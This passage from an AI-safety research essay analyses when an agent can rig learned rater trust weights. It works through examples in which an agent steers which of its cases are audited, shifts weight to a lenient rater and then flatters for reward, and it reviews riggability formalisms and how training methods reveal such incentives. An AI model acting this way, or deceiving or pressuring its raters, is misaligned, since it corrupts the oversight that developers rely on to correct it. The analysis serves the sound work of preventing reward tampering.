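| $A_2$ | Decision | What the agent does later |
| $Y_2$ | Chance | The raters' ratings of $A_2$ |
| $R_1$, $R_2$ | Utility | The observed reward at each step |

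The first action affects its own ratings and determines which audit signal the system looks up. The system compares the two to set the weights, and the weights help to determine the later reward. The path is therefore

$$A_1 \to (Y_1, Z_1) \to W_2 \to R_2.$$

The weights lie between a decision and a utility node, so the diagram cannot rule out an incentive to change them. (The path $A_1 \to Y_1 \to R_1$ is also there, but that is just the agent earning good ratings for its work.)

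There is an arrow from $A_1$ to $Z_1$ because the agent chooses the action that the signal is about. The arrow is easy to leave out because Ghasemi and Crowley describe the facts behind an audit as existing independently of social consensus.

The arrows in the diagram depend on how the weights are learned. If a system judges raters by their agreement with one another, there is no $Z_1$, and the path runs only through the ratings. Huang and colleagues' method fixes the weights before training, so no arrow leads from the agent's decisions to the weights. The agent then has no incentive to change them within the run, whatever numbers are used. A diagram that also covers later refitting would need to include that arrow.

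Strictly speaking, the graph test applies only to problems with one decision, and this problem has two. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. An analyst can study one decision and assume that every other decision follows a fixed rule, although real policies may adapt. Or the analyst can treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision, but can then no longer tell which choice the incentive applies to.

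The test is less reliable when there are several decision-makers. In actor-critic training, the actor chooses actions and is trained to get a high score from the critic, which is trained to predict the real reward accurately. According to the test, the actor has no incentive to control the state of the world, since its utility is only the critic's score. Yet the actor behaves as if it had one, because the critic's scores adapt to the actions' real effects. Something similar could happen with raters. The diagram above assumes that the raters and the update rule respond in fixed ways, but Ghasemi and Crowley simulated raters who changed their bias to win back lost weight. Those raters would need their own decision nodes.

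### An example with two raters

This constructed example has the same kind of disagreement as the budget example, but ratings run from 0 to 1 to keep the arithmetic short. A strict rater and a lenient rater each start with a weight of 1/2. The system audits only the first step, and it gives the reward for that step before it updates the weights. It uses Ghasemi and Crowley's update rule with $\eta = \ln 3$, so it divides a rater's weight by 3 if they are off by 1, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

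At the first step, the agent chooses which of two cases to work on. In the plain case, its answer contains an ordinary mistake, which the strict rater catches and the lenient one misses. In the awkward case, its answer is right but uses an unfamiliar method, so the strict rater marks it wrong while the lenient rater gives it full marks as usual. The audit signal equals the true value, meaning the intended reward.

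| First step | True value | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Observed reward | Weights afterwards (strict, lenient) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain case | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| Awkward case | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/4, 3/4 |

In the awkward case, for example, the strict rater's weight drops from 1/2 to 1/6 while the lenient rater's stays at 1/2. Dividing both by their total of 2/3 gives weights of 1/4 and 3/4. Only the audit signal differs between the two cases. The two raters give the same ratings in both, so the agent earns 0.5 either way.

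Ten more steps follow, and at each one the agent can do honest work or flatter. Both raters give honest work 0.6, which is also its true value. The strict rater gives flattery 0 and the lenient rater gives it 1, while its true value is 0. The observed reward for flattery therefore equals the lenient rater's weight, so flattery gets a higher observed reward than honest work once this weight is above 0.6.

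| First step | Ten later steps | Total observed reward | Total true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain case | Honest work | 6.5 | 6 |
| Plain case | Flattery | 3.0 | 0 |
| Awkward case | Honest work | 6.5 | 7 |
| Awkward case | Flattery | 8.0 | 1 |

The agent can get at most 6.5 in observed reward after the plain case and 8.0 after the awkward case, so an agent that maximises observed reward starts with the awkward case and then flatters. This plan's observed reward is 1.5 higher than that of the best plan that starts with the plain case, but its true value is 1 instead of 6.

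The agent gained by choosing what the system audited. Every audit was accurate. The strict rater was wrong about the awkward case and the lenient rater was right, so the system had good grounds for moving weight from the strict rater to the lenient one. The agent didn't break into anything or deceive anyone about the answer in that case.

The formal definition confirms that the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the weights, which the graph alone could not establish. Suppose the later steps choose whatever gives the most reward under the current weights. If the agent still chooses the awkward case but the weights take the values they would have had after the plain case, the total drops from 8.0 to 6.5. The agent has the incentive because these totals differ and the plan that gives 8.0 is the only optimal one.

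In the example, the agent chooses the awkward case *because of* the weights. This follows from a definition of intention that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) examines and refines. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if it would have acted differently had it been unable to influence that variable. If the weights stayed at 1/2 whatever happened at the first step, flattery would yield only 0.5, and either case followed by honest work would yield 6.5. The agent would then have no reason to prefer the awkward case.

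An observer could not tell this from the first step alone. An agent that cared only about true value would also begin with the awkward case, because a correct answer is worth 1 and a mistaken one 0. The two agents differ only in how they use the new weights. The one that cares about true value would work honestly, for a true value of 7.

### The conditions for an incentive

Let $w$ be the lenient rater's weight after the first step. From then on, the most that the agent can earn per step is

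$$V(w) = \max(0.6,\; w).$$

Suppose that the agent takes $n$ later steps into account, and that choosing the awkward case costs it $c$ in reward at the first step. It gains from choosing that case if

$$n\,\big[V(w_{\text{awkward}}) - V(w_{\text{plain}})\big] > c.$$

With the numbers above, the left side is $10 \times (0.75 - 0.6) = 1.5$ and $c$ is 0, so the inequality holds. It fails if the two weights are equal, if $V$ is the same for both, if $n$ is 0, or if $c$ is too large. An incentive therefore requires four conditions: the agent can move the weights, the raters disagree about outcomes that the agent can reach, the agent plans past the update, and the gain exceeds $c$. The inequality implies all four as long as $c$ isn't negative, but it is useful to list them separately because different parts of a system determine them.

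#### Moving the weights

If the weights stay at 1/2 whatever the agent does, flattery earns 0.5 per step and honest work earns 0.6. Both first steps then lead to 6.5, so the agent no longer has an incentive to change the weights.

The weights also have to move far enough to create an incentive. After one audit of the awkward case, the lenient rater's weight is above 0.6 only if $\eta$ is greater than $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. At $\eta = 0.4$ the weight reaches 0.599, and honest work still yields slightly more reward. A slow update is weak protection, though, because the effects of audits accumulate. With the same $\eta$, a second audited awkward case would raise the weight to 0.69.

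Taking the choice away from the agent removes the incentive but not necessarily the harm. Suppose a coin toss decides which case the agent gets first, so the agent can't steer the weights. In half of all runs, it still gets the awkward case first. The reward function then goes wrong even though the agent didn't try to change it, and because flattery now yields a reward of 0.75, the agent flatters for ten steps.

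#### Disagreement between the raters

For any outcome, the observed reward is

$$y_{\text{strict}} + w\,(y_{\text{lenient}} - y_{\text{strict}}),$$

so the weight matters exactly as much as the raters disagree. If the lenient rater also gave flattery a 0, or if the agent had no opportunity to flatter, the ten later steps would earn 6 under any weights. The incentive would vanish even though the raters disagreed at the first step and the weights moved as before.

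The diagram would look the same in that case. The reward formula still contains the weights, so the arrow from $W_2$ to $R_2$ remains. But changing the weights no longer changes the reward, so the path can exist without giving the agent an incentive to change them.

A small disagreement may not be enough either. At a lenient weight of 0.75, flattery beats honest work only if the lenient rater scores it above 0.8. Below that, the raters still disagree about flattery, but it isn't the agent's best option under either weighting the agent can bring about.

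The incentive can exist even if the later behaviour isn't bad. If the agent in the example couldn't flatter, and the lenient rater gave honest work 0.8 while the strict rater still gave it 0.6, each later step would earn 0.65 after the plain case and 0.75 after the awkward one. The agent would gain 1.0 over ten steps by moving the weights, even though it would do the same work either way. Someone who watched only that work couldn't tell that the agent had gained from its first choice.

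#### Planning past the update

An agent that counts only the first step's reward gets 0.5 in either case, so it has no reason to prefer one. Each later step it counts in full adds 0.15 to the gain, so an agent that counts all ten later steps in full would gain 1.5. An agent that halves the value of reward with each step of delay would gain about 0.15 in total.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where influencing a person lowers the reward at first. The system can change the person's state of mind, which determines how that person evaluates what it does. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and the first time the system shows him one, the reward is −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further showing at 100. Over two steps, the loss and the gain cancel. If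 the system maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations over any longer period, its optimal policy is to show him conspiracy theories every time.

Carroll and colleagues also show that, under weak conditions, this objective leads to incentives for influence whenever the horizon is long enough. Short horizons do not fully solve the problem, since they can create other incentives for influence.

Which rewards count as "past the update" depends on the order of operations. Ghasemi and Crowley's algorithm updates the weights before it computes the reward for the audited step. With this order, the reward in the two-rater example would be 0.25 for the plain case and 0.75 for the awkward one. The best totals would become 6.25 and 8.25, so the gap would grow from 1.5 to 2. More importantly, even an agent that considered only the immediate reward would now prefer the awkward case. The condition is therefore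 that some of the reward the agent counts is computed after the update, even if it is only the reward for the audited step.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an incentive outside an agent's decision problem has no effect on its behaviour, however people describe it. The example's gain over ten later steps therefore doesn't affect an agent that maximises one step at a time, because the gain isn't part of that agent's decision problem.

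The agent's information also affects how much it gains. Suppose the system audits the first step with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the weights unchanged. If an information link tells the agent whether the audit took place, its expected gain from the awkward case is a tenth of 1.5, or 0.15. Without the link, the lenient rater's expected weight is 0.525, and flattering throughout would earn less than honest work.

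However, the agent can test whether the weights have moved by flattering once and looking at its reward, which is 0.75 if they have and 0.5 if they haven't. In nine runs out of ten the agent loses 0.1 by testing, and in the tenth it goes on to gain the full 1.5, for an average gain of 0.06. Hiding the weights makes the incentive smaller, but an agent that sees its own reward can still gain by changing them.

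It is unclear how much an agent must understand to act on this incentive. Everitt and colleagues allow that it may take advanced causal reasoning, but they note that competence often comes before comprehension. *Math for AI safety* reports a theorem about agents that keep choosing well when their environment changes in many small ways. For almost all suitable causal diagrams, such an agent's behaviour is enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. If rater weights affect its utility, that model would have to include them. The theorem's assumption would be hard for any trained system to meet, since the agent must choose near-optimally under all of these changes, including some that hide part of what it normally sees.

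#### Gain and cost

Steering towards the awkward case may lose the agent some reward, either because the case is rare and takes time to find or because the work earns less than other work available at that step. If the loss is 2, the best total after the awkward case drops from 8.0 to 6.0, and the agent does better with the plain case and honest work. The two options are equal when the loss is 1.5.

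The gain can also be zero because the agent already gets the maximum reward. If both raters gave honest work the top rating of 1, no set of weights could make flattery score higher than honest work. This corresponds to the exception Everitt and colleagues make for a reward function that already gives the maximum reward everywhere. This case is probably rare in practice, since raters who give everything the top score provide nothing to learn from.

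Further audits reduce the gain by an amount that depends on whether the agent can predict them. Suppose the system also audits the second step and the agent is flattering at that step. The lenient rater is off by 1 and the strict rater is right, so the weights return to 1/2 each. The agent keeps the 0.75 from that step and does honest work for the remaining nine. Its total is 6.65, so its gain over the plain case falls from 1.5 to 0.15. But if the agent knows the second audit is coming, it can do honest work at that step. Both raters then match the audit signal, the weights stay at 1/4 and 3/4, and the agent flatters for the other nine steps. Its total is 7.85, only 0.15 less than without the second audit.

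## When is changing the weights tampering and when is it learning?

A trust estimate is supposed to change with new evidence about the raters, and the agent's own work supplies much of that evidence. An agent can therefore shift its raters' weights without doing anything wrong. Suppose an assistant answers a legal question, and an audit of the answer reveals that one rater knows no law. The assistant's answer has led to a lower weight for that rater, as the developers intended.

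A definition based on influence alone would treat this as suspect. Carroll and colleagues compare what happens under a policy $\pi$ with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The policy influences the reward if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of reward functions over time and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of inaction. This comparison suits a person like Bob, whose opinions would have developed in some direction anyway. It suits rater weights less well, because an inactive agent gives the raters nothing to rate and the weights stay where they started. Almost any useful work then counts as influence.

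Separating tampering from learning requires a narrower test. One candidate is whether the agent broke the assumptions under which the designers let the reward function change. Another is whether the agent's choices change the reward function it can expect to end up with.

### Breaking the designers' conditions

Designers who let a reward function change expect it to eventually match the intended one if certain conditions hold, though they may never have written these conditions down. Everitt and colleagues define reward-function tampering as influencing the implemented reward function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

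In the grid world of rocks and diamonds, an agent that avoids the user's tile therefore tampers as much as one that flips a parameter, even though it touches nothing. Formally, the conditions are a set of permitted state-action pairs. Nobody can identify tampering from an ordinary Markov decision process alone, because someone must first specify which part of the environment is the reward function and which conditions apply to it.

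Designers who use learned rater weights would plausibly rely on at least these conditions:

- The audited cases are representative of the cases in which the system will use the weights.
- The raters give their own judgements, free of pressure from the agent.
- Nobody removes a rater for being strict.
- Only the update rule changes the stored weights.

The assistant with the legal question breaks none of the conditions, as long as legal questions are a normal part of its work. An assistant breaks the condition about strictness if it stalls whenever a strict rater is on duty, until an administrator takes that rater off the project.

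The constructed example with a strict and a lenient rater is harder to classify. The agent chose the awkward case, the strict rater misjudged an unfamiliar method, and that one error set the weights for ten steps of quite different work. If the designers had assumed that the audited case would be typical, the agent tampered, because its choice made that assumption false. If they had told the agent to start with whichever case it liked, it is hard to name a condition that it broke, even though the later reward function is just as wrong.

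An agent that cared only about true value would act the same way in the awkward case. Because the formal conditions depend only on states and actions, either both agents are tampering or neither is, whatever their motives.

If a designer tried to avoid these difficulties by requiring the weights to end up accurate, an agent would count as tampering whenever its honest work happened to discredit a good rater. The definition is only as useful as its conditions, and a condition is most useful if someone can check it before the weights go wrong.

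### Weights, facts and fixed errors

An agent can also get undeserved reward without touching the weights. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with a reward function's input as a separate problem. The agent does this when it changes how the information the reward function receives relates to the facts that matter, beyond what the designers intended. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts a falsified report and a hidden observation in this category.

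A third possibility is that the reward function already gives some bad outcome a high reward, and the agent produces that outcome. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) calls this reward gaming and distinguishes it from both kinds of tampering.

The budget example can illustrate all three. With equal weights, the correcting answer earns 7.0 and the pleasing answer 5.5.

| Kind of behaviour | What the assistant does | What changes | Reward for the pleasing answer |
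| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering with the weights | Steers audits towards covering notes until rater A's weight is 0.2 | The rule that combines the ratings | 7.6 |
| Deceiving a rater about the facts | Gives rater A an altered copy of the budget in which the sums work, so A rates the answer 8, not 2 | What rater A knows | 8.5 |
| Exploiting a fixed error | Praises the budget because rater B always likes praise | Nothing | 5.5 |

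Exploiting rater B's error isn't the agent's best option at equal weights, but it is once the weights have shifted to 0.2 and 0.8. Tampering with the weights can therefore make a previously harmless flaw in one rater worth exploiting.

Deception can also move the weights. Suppose an audit of the pleasing answer uses the original budget and the same update speed ($\eta = 0.5$). Without the altered copy, rater A's weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.97. With the altered copy, A is off by 6 and B by 7, and A's weight rises only to 0.62 because the system treats the error the assistant caused as A's own.

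Pressuring a rater is tampering. Suppose the assistant wears rater A down until A gives an 8 to answers that A knows are wrong. The implemented reward function includes the ratings as well as the weights, so the assistant has changed it by changing how A turns facts into ratings, even though the weights are the same and A isn't mistaken about anything.

Papers use the term "reward tampering" differently. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) classifies sycophancy as reward hacking, reserves "reward tampering" for manipulating the reward process to gain reward, and uses a separate term for manipulation that reinforces some other undesired behaviour, such as promoting a brand. Everitt and colleagues define tampering without mentioning a purpose, so their definition could cover such a case if the agent broke one of the designers' conditions.

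### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, offer a test that needs no list of conditions. They study an agent that learns its reward function while also trying to maximise it. The agent takes $n$ actions and receives an observation after each, which together form a history $h_n$. It doesn't know which environment $\mu$ it is in, but it has a prior $\xi$, a probability for each possible environment. A learning process $\rho$ is any rule that gives the probability of each reward function $R$ after a complete history:

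$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The definition is deliberately loose. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, points out that the definition includes an AI that writes down its own reward function and then obeys it.

After a given history, the expected reward function is the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R.$$

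The process is *unriggable* if, from any point $h_m$ in the history, the expected result is the same whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows from there. That is,

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

doesn't depend on $\pi$. If it does, the process is *riggable*.

The post explains this with a coin that decides between two reward functions. If the agent looks at the coin, it becomes certain of one function or the other, with equal probability. If it doesn't look, it stays at 50-50. The expected reward function is an even mix in both cases, so looking doesn't rig the process. But if the agent can turn the coin over, it can make either function certain, so the process is riggable.

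A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent can only find out what they are. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives probabilities of reward functions for each environment, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The history appears on the right-hand side only as evidence about $\mu$. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no policy can change what the agent should expect to discover about a fixed fact. (Everitt and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" more loosely, for any process whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable.)

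### The child who asks one parent

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child chooses between a reward function for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor. The banker function is easier to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor function yields 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever function that parent names. The same rule can count as learning or tampering, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

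| The child's prior | Expected function after asking the mother | Expected function after asking the father | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
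| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and asking either of them reveals it.

If all four combinations are equally likely, the child can't predict either answer and so can't steer the expected result. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother would make the banker function certain, and asking the father would make the doctor function certain. For the process to be uninfluenceable, a rule $\eta$ would have to make this one environment determine both functions. No rule can do that, so the process is influenceable.

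If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking, and choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the reward function. The child asks the mother because the function she names yields more reward.

Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever function the child ends up with. Asking her now earns less than asking the father under either function, 9 rather than 10 under the banker function and 0 rather than 1 under the doctor function. But the child compares 9 under the banker function with 1 under the doctor function, and still asks the mother. The child gives up reward with certainty under every candidate function in order to end up with the one that gives higher rewards.

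An optimal agent never makes this kind of sacrifice if its learning process is unriggable. A process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. The relabelling replaces each function with another and preserves mixtures, so an even mix of two functions becomes an even mix of their replacements. A riggable process might therefore cause no sacrifice with its actual reward functions, but its structure does not rule one out.

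### Throwing a game of chess

An agent can manipulate an unriggable process too. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess. If it plays white, its reward function gives 1 for a white win, and if it plays black, 1 for anything else. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions without swapping the sides. It would then play white and be rewarded when white doesn't win, or play black and be rewarded when white wins.

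Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The test doesn't detect this because it averages over the coin toss, and the swap's effects on the reward function after heads and after tails cancel out. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guesses that the agent's decision has no effect on the reward function in any individual case when a process is uninfluenceable, but only has no effect on average when it is unriggable.

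A theorem nevertheless shows that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process on a suitable set of environments that has the same expected reward function after every history. The new prior gives each observation the same probability as the old one. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore has the same optimal behaviour under both processes.

The replacement can look strange. For the child who thinks all four combinations are equally likely, Armstrong and colleagues construct one in which a "banker" answer from both parents means $\tfrac{3}{2}$ of the banker function minus $\tfrac{1}{2}$ of the doctor function, though it is hard to imagine a parent who means that by "banker". If the parents would disagree, the function is an even mix of the two. When the mother says "banker", these two possibilities are equally likely and average out to the banker function, as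 required.

The chess example shows how little the theorem guarantees about safety. The chess process is unriggable, so it too has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, and the agent under that counterpart also throws the game. The introductory post acknowledges that the theorem may also need environments that can't occur. In this example, they would include ones where the coin's result depends on whether the agent made the swap.

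A comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* raises a more basic problem. If the reward function always measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles, the learning process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Fixed rater weights have the same limitation, since the agent can still deceive or pressure the raters.

The result also depends on what one counts as the reward function. Armstrong and colleagues count any rule that scores complete histories. One could therefore combine the ratings, the audits and every change in the weights into a single fixed rule, which the agent could not rig. They note that one can't tell from this combined rule whether the process behind it was riggable. Their test may not need a list of conditions, but like Everitt and colleagues' definition, it needs someone to decide which parts of the world belong to the reward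 function.

### The parents in a grid world

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. The agent can go up to a pile of money, worth 10 under the banker function, or down to a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function, and each turn reduces its reward by 0.1. The father is closer than the mother. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, it keeps an even mix of the banker and doctor functions.

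The agents used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much total reward each action in each state leads to. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the standard agent with one that always had the reward function she would name.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its value by its own reward function | Its value by the mother's answer | Value for the comparison agent |
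| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say "banker", the comparison agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent makes a detour to hear an answer it could have predicted, because the banker function becomes certain only once she has spoken. Going straight to the money would have scored higher on both reward functions.

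When both parents would say "doctor", the agent gets the same answer whichever parent it asks, but the process is still riggable because the agent can refuse to ask. If it refuses, it keeps an even mix of the two reward functions, so the money appears to be worth 5. Under the doctor function, which either parent would have named, the agent earns nothing and is penalized for the turn.

The case in which all four combinations are equally likely shows the harm an unriggable but influenceable process can do. The agent asks the father because he is closer, but he disagrees with the mother half the time. The agent does slightly better than the comparison agent by its own reward function, but earns less than half as much by the mother's answer.

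These are toy experiments, with a grid of twelve squares and agents that always knew which reward function or mixture currently applied. The experiments show that an ordinary training method can find the behaviour the mathematics predicts, including refusing to learn. They do not estimate how often this would happen in a large system that has to work out how its reward function changes.

### Applying the test to rater weights

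Armstrong and colleagues' test uses probabilities of reward functions, whereas a trust estimate produces weights. As Armstrong notes in *Probabilities, weights, sums* (2020), the difference doesn't matter if the agent will learn nothing more that helps it tell the reward functions apart. An agent that maximises half of one function plus half of another then behaves the same whether the halves are probabilities or weights. In the example with a strict and a lenient rater, the system audits only the first step, so the weights can be treated as probabilities from then on.

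Let $R_S$ be the reward function that follows the strict rater and $R_L$ the one that follows the lenient rater. After the plain case, the expected reward function is

$$\tfrac{3}{4} R_S + \tfrac{1}{4} R_L,$$

and after the awkward case it is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} R_S + \tfrac{3}{4} R_L.$$

The agent chooses the case, so the expected reward function depends on its policy and the process is riggable. The two results differ by $\tfrac{1}{2}(R_S - R_L)$, which is zero wherever the raters agree.

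The example can also produce a sacrifice like the child's. Suppose choosing the awkward case lowers the agent's reward at the first step by 1, which is less than the 1.5 it gains from the new weights. The agent otherwise earns 0.5 at the first step, as before. The table shows the scores of three plans under both candidate reward functions.

| Plan | Total at weights ¾ strict, ¼ lenient | Total at weights ¼ strict, ¾ lenient | Observed reward |
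| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain case, then honest work | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Plain case, then flattery | 3.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Awkward case, then flattery | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The agent picks the awkward case and then flatters, because this gives the highest observed reward. Starting with the plain case and then flattering would score 1 point higher under either reward function. The agent gives up that point only to determine which function will score its flattery.

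The result depends on what the agent knows, as it did for the child. Suppose the agent must choose between two cases, knowing that one is plain and the other awkward but not which is which. Each choice then leads to either set of weights with equal probability. The expected reward function is an even mix whichever case the agent picks, so the process is unriggable, though still influenceable. Once the agent can recognise cases that make the strict rater look bad, the same audits and update rule become riggable. A system that passes the test early in training could therefore fail it later because the agent has learned more about its raters.

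The post introducing the paper describes a riggable process that closely resembles a learned trust estimate. An AI has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. Once it is sure enough which guard is truthful, it asks that guard and adopts the answer as its goal. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives a version with numbers, in which the AI is 98 per cent sure that it has found the truthful guard and will commit to that guard's answer at 99 per cent. It expects the guard to say "cake", but would find "death" easier to maximise. It therefore does best to stop investigating at 98 per cent, or to take control of the guard and force the other answer.

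By the post's standard, the process would be a proper learning process if the AI had to ask a random guard immediately and obey. This is awkward for anyone designing a trust estimate, because checking a source's reliability before obeying it seems clearly better than obeying a source at random. The AI can rig the check because it controls the investigation, but it has no control when it must ask a random guard. In Ghasemi and Crowley's systems, by contrast, audits happen at random and the agent can't refuse one, though it still chooses the actions that are audited.

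### Correction by humans

The strongest reason to doubt the test comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who invented it. They write that a learning process which humans can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable", because an agent's behaviour affects whether people notice a problem, when they step in and what they change. Developers who insisted on an unriggable process might have to give up the ability to repair a reward function after launch. OpenAI made such a repair when it withdrew the GPT-4o update and changed its reward signals.

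The grid world of rocks and diamonds shows how the two tests differ. The agent's final reward function depends on whether it visits the user, so the process is riggable. But riggability doesn't determine whether visiting or avoiding the user is the problem. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the problem is avoiding the user, because the designers assumed that the visit would happen.

The test also doesn't measure how much the agent can gain. Suppose a supervisor watches the agent in the two-rater example and resets both weights to ½ as soon as it flatters. This has the same effect as an audit that catches the agent flattering at the second step, and cuts its gain from 1.5 to 0.15. The process is still riggable, though, because both the weights and the supervisor's reset depend on what the agent does.

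So the objection is sound if developers use the test to decide which systems to allow, because they would reject this supervisor along with the problem it mostly solves. The test is more useful for finding places where an agent's choices shift the reward function it can expect. Developers then need the designers' conditions to judge whether a shift is legitimate, and the numbers to see whether the agent gains from it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

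Passing the test also has drawbacks. Developers must settle much of the process in advance, including what its terms refer to. If the rule is to ask a parent, they have to define "asking" and "parent", and for rater weights they would have to define terms such as "rater" and "audit". An uninfluenceable learner may also ignore a correction. Everitt and colleagues explain that an agent which uses human feedback as evidence of the intended reward function won't learn from feedback it judges uninformative. This helps if the feedback is wrong, but an agent with a mistaken model of how people give feedback could dismiss a correction that was right.

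## Which training procedures act on the incentive?

In the two-rater example, an agent can earn 8.0 by starting with the awkward case and then flattering, while honest work earns at most 6.5. Some training procedures would lead the agent to the higher-reward plan and others wouldn't, even with the same raters, audits and update rule. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise performance. It calls the incentive revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it wouldn't. A hidden incentive is still present, so a change in the training procedure can reveal it.

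An agent that plans with a model of the update rule can work out in advance that the awkward case will leave the lenient rater with three quarters of the weight, and use this on its first attempt. A model-free learner only becomes more likely to repeat what earned reward. It learns the plan if it happens to try it and training credits the later reward to the first choice.

### How later reward reaches the first choice

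A one-step learner credits each action only with the reward that immediately follows it. Both cases earn 0.5 at the first step, so this learner has no preference between them.

Q-learning adds an estimate of what the agent can earn afterwards. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updates its estimate by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

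where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ sets how much later reward counts. SARSA, a close relative, uses the next action the agent actually takes instead of the best one available.

If the state includes the rater weights, both methods can learn that the ten later steps are worth 7.5 after the awkward case and 6 after the plain one, and so prefer the awkward case. But if the state omits the weights and the later steps look the same after either case, $s'$ is the same state both times and has the same estimated value. The learner then has no reason to prefer the awkward case, even with $\gamma = 1$.

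Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), Ghasemi and Crowley's audit method, leaves the weights out in this way because its policy depends only on the state. But a language model's state is usually the whole conversation so far, so the model can infer the weights if the conversation includes the first case.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, can run a whole episode, add up the reward that followed each action, and make actions with high totals more likely. Those totals reflect the actual weights, whether or not the policy can observe them. Suppose a policy that can't observe the weights flatters with probability $f$ at each later step. Starting with the awkward case then earns more than starting with the plain one by

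$$10 f\,(0.75 - 0.25) = 5f.$$

A policy that flatters a tenth of the time therefore gets 0.5 extra for choosing the awkward case. Flattery may earn less than honest work at first. If the policy chooses each case half the time, flattery earns 0.5 on average and honest work earns 0.6. But training keeps making the awkward case more common, and flattery earns more once that case comes up more than 70 per cent of the time. If the policy has one adjustable number for each choice and starts with even odds, gradient ascent on the expected total passes that point, and the policy ends up choosing the awkward case and then flattering.

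| Training method | Policy can observe the weights | Policy can't observe the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-step learning | No preference between the cases, but flatters after the awkward one | No preference, and works honestly unless the awkward case comes up more than 70 per cent of the time |
| Q-learning or SARSA over all eleven steps | Awkward case, then flattery | As for one-step learning |
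| Policy gradient on whole episodes | Awkward case, then flattery | Can also reach the awkward case, then flattery |

Ghasemi and Crowley designed ESA to work with either Q-learning or PPO, a policy-gradient method, so the choice between them matters here. Their PPO version blends the actual later rewards with a learned estimate of future reward. With $\gamma = 1$ and a blending parameter of 0.95, about 76 per cent of the $5f$ is still credited to the first choice even if that estimate ignores the weights.

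Episode length sets another limit. ESA carries the weights over from one episode to the next, but neither version credits an action with reward from a later episode. In a system that trains on single responses and updates the weights between batches, the agent gets no credit for changing them, though its behaviour can still change them by accident.

### Scoring a step after the update

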